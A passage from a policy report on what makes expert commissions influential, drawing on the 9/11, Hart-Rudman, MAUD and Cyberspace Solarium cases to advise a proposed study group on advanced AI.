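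### Are reports on AI out of date on publication?

Some parts of a report on AI will soon be out of date. The National Security Commission on AI published its final report twenty months before ChatGPT was released, and a chapter from that time on what AI can do would now need complete rewriting. Advice about institutions lasts longer. The shared computing resource for researchers that the commission recommended is at least as useful now as it was in 2021, because the most capable models have become so expensive to train.

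Zegart's research supports this distinction. *9/11* (Zegart, 2007), a short account of her book, reports that 84 per cent of the intelligence recommendations dealt with four problems, including poor information sharing and weak priorities. Investigators identified the same problems after the attacks, when some of the advice was ten years old and still correct.

A report can become more useful with time. In January 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that a direct attack on American citizens at home was likely within 25 years. According to Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), the media barely covered the report and the new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's co-chairs to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November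 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department wouldn't exist without the commission.

MAUD's estimates were wrong too. The first bomb was ready about a year and a half later than the committee predicted, and the one dropped on Hiroshima was roughly eight times as powerful as it predicted. Neither error changed the decision, because Churchill only needed to know that a bomb was possible and might affect the war. A study group should check whether errors in its own forecasts would change its advice, and say which recommendations would still hold if advanced AI arrived two years earlier or later than expected.

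A more dangerous problem is that a law based on an expert report can fail to cover techniques invented later. The 1990 embryology act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. Scientists then cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, and in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the act did not cover human embryos made that way. Parliament had to pass an emergency law against reproductive cloning within weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling. An AI law that defined dangerous models by today's training methods could similarly miss models trained in new ways, which is another reason to base rules on what a system can do.

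AI can also shorten the work. Sweden's commission used machine translation and light human editing to put its nearly 70,000-word report into English in a few days instead of several weeks. That saves little time compared with a year of hearings, but a group that updates its findings every six months would save it with each update.

### What makes influence more likely?

The table grades the evidence for eight conditions. The evidence is at most moderately strong for each, because nobody can randomly assign governments to crises or commissions.

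| Condition | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis | Tama's tests and case studies; fits Zegart's low figures for the quiet 1990s | Moderately strong, for US national security |
| A narrow question | Tama's tests; MAUD. The 9/11 Commission had a broad remit and the highest score | Moderate |
| Appointment by the executive | Tama's tests. Congress created the 9/11 Commission and the AI commission | Moderate in the US, unknown elsewhere |
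| A sponsor in power | Case studies, including Lieberman and Townsend | Moderate, but hard to separate from a government's existing wishes |
| Agreement among members | Case studies and interviews; Warnock succeeded despite dissents | Moderate to weak |
| Follow-up after the report | The 9/11 Commission's campaign; Oliphant's visit to America | Moderate to weak |
| More academics | Christensen and Hesstvedt's citation counts | Weak for policy, better for public debate |
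| Draft legal text | Two US technology commissions | Weak |

After a serious AI accident, ministers might have only a few weeks in which the public and parliament would support major changes. A group that had already written and costed proposals could be very influential then, even if ministers had ignored it for two years. This is a good reason to appoint one before anything goes wrong, although, judging by Tama's figures, its first report may disappoint.

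Expert groups on advanced AI seem to need a broad remit, which conflicts with asking them a narrow question. The best compromise is probably to keep the remit broad but publish separate short reports on specific decisions, such as how to protect the power grid. Tama found that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, though his data don't clearly show that commissions with fewer recommendations do better. A group with 75 proposals should therefore choose the four or five it most wants people to remember.

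The evidence seems to count against letting members publish dissents. More than two thirds of the commissions Tama studied reported unanimously, and members of the 9/11 Commission held back minority opinions to protect the report's impact. Only 11 of the 18 members of President Obama's commission on the federal deficit supported its final plan in 2010, and Congress didn't enact it. A study group could still publish its members' different forecasts and aim for unanimity only in its advice on urgent steps. If it hid a serious disagreement, it would gain some influence but risk losing trust later.

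Expert groups can save legislators time by drafting legal text, especially in the United States, where legislators can attach it to the annual defence act. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a congressional commission on cyberattacks, published legislative proposals after its March 2020 report. The defence act that adopted the AI commission's early advice also created the post of national cyber director, the Solarium commission's best-known proposal. But sitting members of Congress chaired the Solarium commission, and their votes and contacts may have mattered more than the drafting. ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* points out that nothing obliges Congress or the executive to act on a commission's recommendations, so commissions have to rely on persuasion.

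Persuading a government to act on recommendations takes staff, and most groups lose theirs when they report. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission, told Tama that getting anything through Congress required a "full-court press" and admitted that his commission had not made one. The 9/11 Commission's members kept campaigning with private money after it closed. Schmidt later funded a new organisation to continue the AI commission's work. Private money is risky for a group on AI because the people most willing to pay may own shares in AI companies. Keeping two of the model group's four staff for a year would cost a government about €240,000 at the salaries assumed earlier. They could brief legislators, track each recommendation and tell the public which ones the government had dropped.
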